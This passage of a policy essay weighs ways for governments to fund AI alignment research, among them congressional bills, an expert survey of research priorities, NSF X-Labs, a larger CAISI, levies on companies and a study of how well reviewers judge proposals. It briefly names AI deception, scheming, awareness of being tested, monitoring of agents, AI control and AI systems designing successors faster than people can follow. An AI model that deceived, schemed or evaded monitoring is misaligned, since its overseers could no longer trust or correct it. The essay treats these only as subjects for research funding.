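Congress has taken some steps in this direction. The AI Security and Innovation Act, one of the ten bills, would strengthen federal work on AI risks. The Office of Congresswoman Foushee (2026) reported that the committee had accepted an amendment adding research on the interpretability of frontier systems. *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Kevin Kiley, would have the National Academy of Sciences set up grants for safe AI. It went to the same committee in December 2025 but was not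 among the bills approved in June.

One objection to funding subjects that companies avoid is that companies may avoid them because they are unpromising. Another is that companies may take up a subject before a grant ends, as happened with AI control. Funders could guard against the first problem by asking experts which subjects are worth funding. There has been one fairly detailed attempt to do this.

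*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 researchers to rate subjects from a list of 105 for importance and tractability, each on a scale of 1 to 5. A subject was important if solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to measurable progress. Each subject's score, out of 25, was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

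| Subject | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, awareness of being tested, and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
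| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |

Companies already do a lot of work on most of these subjects, so funding what experts rate highly is a different policy from funding what companies neglect. O'Brien and colleagues partly reconcile the two by recommending independent tests of dangerous abilities, which a company can't provide for its own model. Research on interactions between AI systems fits both policies best, because the experts consistently rated that subject highly and Delaney and colleagues had found no company papers on it.

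Eight subjects scored well on importance but not on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues think these subjects, which include working out how a model reasons internally and extracting the knowledge it contains, need larger, multi-year programmes. If they are right, AI Forge's 12-month projects are too short for the hardest interpretability questions. The experts also preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory, whereas the Alignment Project has funded a lot of theory.

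I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ranking.

Only about one in ten of the 515 people invited took part, and the average subject got about five assessments. The organisers mainly invited people who had written important papers on the listed subjects and asked them to rate the areas they knew, so it is not very surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one subject both important and tractable. The responses date from the winter of 2024–25, before the recent incidents with agents.

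### Computers and model access first

If governments pay for computing before projects, officials don't need to guess which idea will work. The CREATE AI Act would establish the National AI Research Resource, currently a pilot, in law. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously. The committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists an engineers' association and a technology industry group among the bill's supporters. A Lawfare article argues that Congress should pass the bill and increase the resource's funding. In 2023, the federal task force that designed the resource estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

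That is a lot of money, but alignment researchers would share it with every other science. They could spend all their computing time on open-weight models and still not learn what caused a fault in Claude. The bill would provide computing power and datasets, according to the committee's summary, which does not mention companies' checkpoints or training data. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend subsidised access to frontier models, which would cost much less than buying chips but would need the companies' agreement.

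A reasonable compromise would be to reserve some computing time for safety research and negotiate access to models separately. Congress could also require AI companies to grant that access as a condition of federal contracts. Companies would object on security grounds, so researchers might have to work through a remote service like the National Deep Inference Fabric.

### Faster money, full-time teams and prizes

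Supporters of faster funding think that ten months is too long to wait for a grant and that professors with several small grants can't take on big engineering problems. AI Forge already takes the faster approach, with five-page applications. NSF's X-Labs, originally called Tech Labs, is a more ambitious example.

In May 2026, NSF announced up to $1.5 billion over ten years for these labs, which are independent teams paid for reaching milestones. In the nine-month first phase, a team can receive up to $1.5 million. NSF starts deciding after seven months whether to continue, and a successful team can then receive up to $50 million a year for two or three years, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*. After the first phase, all the researchers must work full time, the science policy news service AIP reported. NSF uses flexible contracts exempt from many of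 its usual grant rules.

An X-Lab could give alignment researchers a large permanent engineering team, which universities rarely can. One lab funded at the maximum rate would receive as much in a year as NSF planned to spend on its safety programme in five years. But NSF's five topics so far are scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, protein function and energy-efficient computing. AI for physical systems might suit some of the robotics researchers from the safety programme. In September, NSF asked for ideas for new topics, so it could still add alignment.

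Alignment research would be an awkward fit, though. NSF wants platforms that private investors will eventually pay to develop, and a team working on proofs about what AI can never do might have no product to offer them. Colorado also asks its applicants to show that no American company or agency already supports the technology they propose, which a team working on how to supervise Claude might be unable to do.

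The money would also go to very few teams. Spread evenly at $150 million a year, it would pay for only three labs at the maximum rate. A bad choice would cost far more than one bad grant to a professor. The nine-month trial addresses this risk well because it lets NSF see how a team works before committing most of the money.

Flexible contracts could also allow more political influence, because they leave more to officials' judgement. The House Democrats say that Kratsios's office already influences NSF's funding notices. Kratsios told the committee that nobody in his office was involved in decisions on individual grants. Publishing each lab's milestones and whether it met them would at least let outsiders check the results.

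The White House's *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026) has sections on new kinds of research organisation, new funding mechanisms and prizes. According to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026), it also calls for money to shift from universities towards individual scientists and research done with AI, and large science agencies had 90 days to produce plans. These plans are for science in general, and a shift away from universities could leave academic alignment researchers worse off even if the new funding mechanisms are faster.

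Prizes pay only for results. Congress Docket's *Prize competitions for artificial intelligence research and development* summarises a Senate bill that would have NSF start an AI Grand Challenges Program within a year of enactment. A prize could work well for a fault that researchers can measure, such as sycophancy, particularly if the judges used a hidden test, as Chen and colleagues did. It would work badly for a danger that nobody knows how to test for, because contestants would try to score well on the test instead of reducing the danger.

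### A public laboratory

A government laboratory could do research that companies don't want to publish and that university researchers lack the clearance to see. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposed turning CAISI, the federal centre that helps run AI Forge, into a much stronger body. The new body would conduct and fund research on alignment, control and security. Its director would advise the president on AI risks and could issue urgent warnings through national security channels.

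CAISI is still small. The administration requested $27 million for it in fiscal 2027, an increase of $16 million. Most of the increase is for testing models' capabilities and weaknesses, with $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, offered an amendment to authorise $100 million for the centre but withdrew it, according to the House Science Committee's record of the votes. Support for a larger centre crosses party lines. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the conservative America First Policy Institute, also wants Congress to establish the centre in law and raise its budget.

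The strongest objection is that a government can't compete with AI companies for staff or computing power. Mahmood blames the staffing problem on pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments. By Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing, $27 million would cover about six hours. But a public laboratory can be useful without training a frontier model, as Britain's AISI is when it tests and studies models that companies have already trained.

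Outside research centres could help with hiring because they already have technical staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the government's standards for testing frontier AI. These centres also have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money. The proposal doesn't cover alignment research, but the centres could presumably do that too.

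#### An international effort

The most ambitious proposal is for several countries to share the cost of a single institution, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory. If it trained frontier models, it would need billions of dollars a year, and its members would have to trust one another with technology they consider vital to national security. Joint work on a narrower problem would be much easier to start.

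In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", requesting US support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026) of Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause, but not a pause now.

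Tools for checking that a company has slowed down are hard for any one company to develop alone, because rivals and foreign governments would have to trust them. This makes them a better candidate for public money than many alignment topics, though they would not make the company's models better aligned. The request, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, does not specify an amount or an agency.

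Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, strongly endorsed the request. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to the White House about developing the tools. Congress had made a small start a month before the letter, when the House committee amended the AI Security and Innovation Act to have CAISI assess trends in AI research done by AI.

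### Making companies pay

The case for charging companies is that they create the risk and can afford to study it. Based on Epoch AI's figures, a 1% levy on computing and infrastructure spending would raise nearly $400 million a year from Anthropic alone, almost twice the one-third target for NSF.

Company contributions are currently voluntary. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support along with several philanthropies, has a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The Alignment Project pools company and government money on a larger scale. Voluntary funds are quick to set up, but a company can stop giving, and recipients may hesitate to annoy it.

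A compulsory levy would solve much of that problem, because a company would owe the money whatever the researchers found. But companies might pass the cost on to customers or move some of their computing abroad, and the people running a research fund financed by AI spending would have a reason to want more of that spending. Congress could exempt small developers and put an independent board in charge of the fund. None of the ten House bills appears to include a levy.

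Matched funding is a milder alternative. Lawfare's article cites Sematech, a joint project with American semiconductor companies that had fallen behind Japan's. Congress put nearly $1 billion into it in the 1980s, and the companies had to contribute as well. They had a common foreign rival and wanted better manufacturing, whereas AI companies mostly compete with one another, so matching would probably work best for shared problems such as data poisoning.

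### Leaving alignment to companies

The case for governments to stop funding alignment research deserves serious consideration. Companies have the models, the staff and the money, and they can put a result into a product within months. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an essay that favours more alignment research, argues that such research helps companies compete. If most alignment research does, companies have good reason to pay for it themselves.

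Public money could go to basic science, which companies are less likely to fund. The history of preference learning supports this, since a programme that defined alignment narrowly might have turned down the field's early work on search engines and simulated tasks.

But universities improved alignment methods later in that history, with DPO. Companies are also poor judges of their own products, and they have published little on how chatbots affect people's behaviour. A government could address the first problem by paying for independent testing, but the testers would still need training, which mostly happens at universities.

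Money taken out of alignment research might not go to basic science. Scientific American reported that Kratsios expected total federal science funding to fall in 2027 while the government spent $5 billion from NSF, NASA and other agencies on promoting AI in science. That money is for using AI in research, not for studying how to make AI safe.

The table shows the most concrete version of each proposal and how far it had progressed. Committee approval is an early stage, since both chambers of Congress must pass a bill before the president can sign it.

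| Proposal | Concrete version | Cost | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend far more | One-third target | About $218 million a year at NSF | No mention in the ten House bill summaries |
| Fund neglected topics | Interpretability in the AI Security and Innovation Act | No separate sum | House committee approved it 29–0, June 2026 |
| Fund computing first | CREATE AI Act | $2.6 billion over six years, on a 2023 estimate | House committee approved it 29–0, June 2026 |
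| Fund full-time teams | NSF X-Labs | Up to $1.5 billion over ten years | Open, with no alignment topic |
| Expand a public laboratory | Larger CAISI | $27 million in 2027 | Budget request |
| Develop tools for a slowdown | "Pacing the Frontier" | No sum named | Talks with the White House |
| Make companies pay | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Already running, voluntary |
| Leave it to companies | Cuts to public alignment grants | A saving | No formal plan, though NSF's request would cut AI funding by 32% |

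### Would more money mean more research?

Extra public money might not lead to more research. A company might drop a project that a university has taken on, or NSF might cut another science grant to pay for the new one. A university could also use a grant to hire someone who would otherwise have done similar work at a company. This last possibility is the most worrying in a small field, because doubling the money doesn't double the number of people who can do the work.

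The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. At its average grant of £450,000, the other 41 would have cost about £18 million, or roughly $25 million. Some of them may not have deserved funding, and the applicants may have found money elsewhere. Still, the size of the shortlist suggests that the funder could have spent much more without having to search for more projects.

It is unclear whether NSF could spend $218 million well next year. Projects in the first round of the safety programme averaged about $1 million, so that sum would fund more than 200 new projects a year. Dependable funding would probably increase the number of capable researchers, because students choose their subjects partly by what they can get funding for. A steady increase over five years therefore seems much safer than a sudden one.

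Public funders can best avoid displacing company work by choosing work that companies can't or won't do. Independent tests and proofs with no near-term use are better choices than a new way to train chatbots to follow instructions. Nobody seems to have measured how companies change their alignment spending when governments increase theirs, so confident claims on either side are guesses.

### Does safety research make AI more capable?

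RLHF is the standard example of safety research that sped up AI development, because it helped turn language models into products. Ai2 later used DPO to improve scores in mathematics and coding. If public funders had paid for more of this work in 2020, commercial AI might have arrived sooner.

Whether that is an objection depends on one's view of faster progress. The "clean energy" essay presents the link with competitiveness as an advantage, and a government that wants to stay ahead of China would probably agree. A supporter of "Pacing the Frontier" could see the same link as a reason for caution, since the signatories worry about AI systems designing their successors faster than people can understand them.

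The risk varies by subject. It is highest for research on post-training, because making a model do what people want is very close to making it useful. It is lower for tests for deception, which add little to a model's abilities. AI control is harder to classify, because a company with good safeguards may decide to use a powerful model that it would otherwise have kept switched off.

University grants are also tiny compared with what companies spend on making models better, so most of them can't speed up that progress much. A clever idea can be an exception, as DPO was, but it is hard to know in advance which ideas will be. I think funders should consider this risk when choosing subjects, but it is a weak reason to cut alignment research overall.

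### Can funders pick good projects?

All of these proposals except the last need someone to decide which research deserves support. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and AI models can do this. The results are useful to funding panels, although the study's purpose was to find out whether AI could take over some safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety experiments, based partly on questions behind real projects. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions, compared with 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% afterward, counting only preferences they held with strong confidence.

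For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored at least two points higher than the other. People matched these expert labels about 77% of the time, though this is a rough estimate because it often combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the AI models, at 60%, and most models did not do clearly better than chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Some evidence suggests that models comparing two answers to the same question gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best.

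A real funding panel would probably agree less than 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues removed the close calls, and a panel with money for 60 of 101 shortlisted proposals has to make many of them. Experts could also all prefer a project that fails, and finding out how often that happens would require following both funded and rejected proposals for years.

Some of the reviewers' disagreements before the discussion were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because a reviewer had misread the proposal. Funders that only average separate written reviews could correct such misreadings cheaply by having the reviewers talk to each other.

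If experts are this unsure, a funder should be wary of putting most of its money into a few projects at the start. It could give many teams enough money for a first experiment, then extend the grants of those that learn something, including those that show convincingly that an idea doesn't work. X-Labs has a trial period but plans to fund only a few teams afterwards. NSF's ordinary grants support more teams but commit the money for years based on a written proposal.
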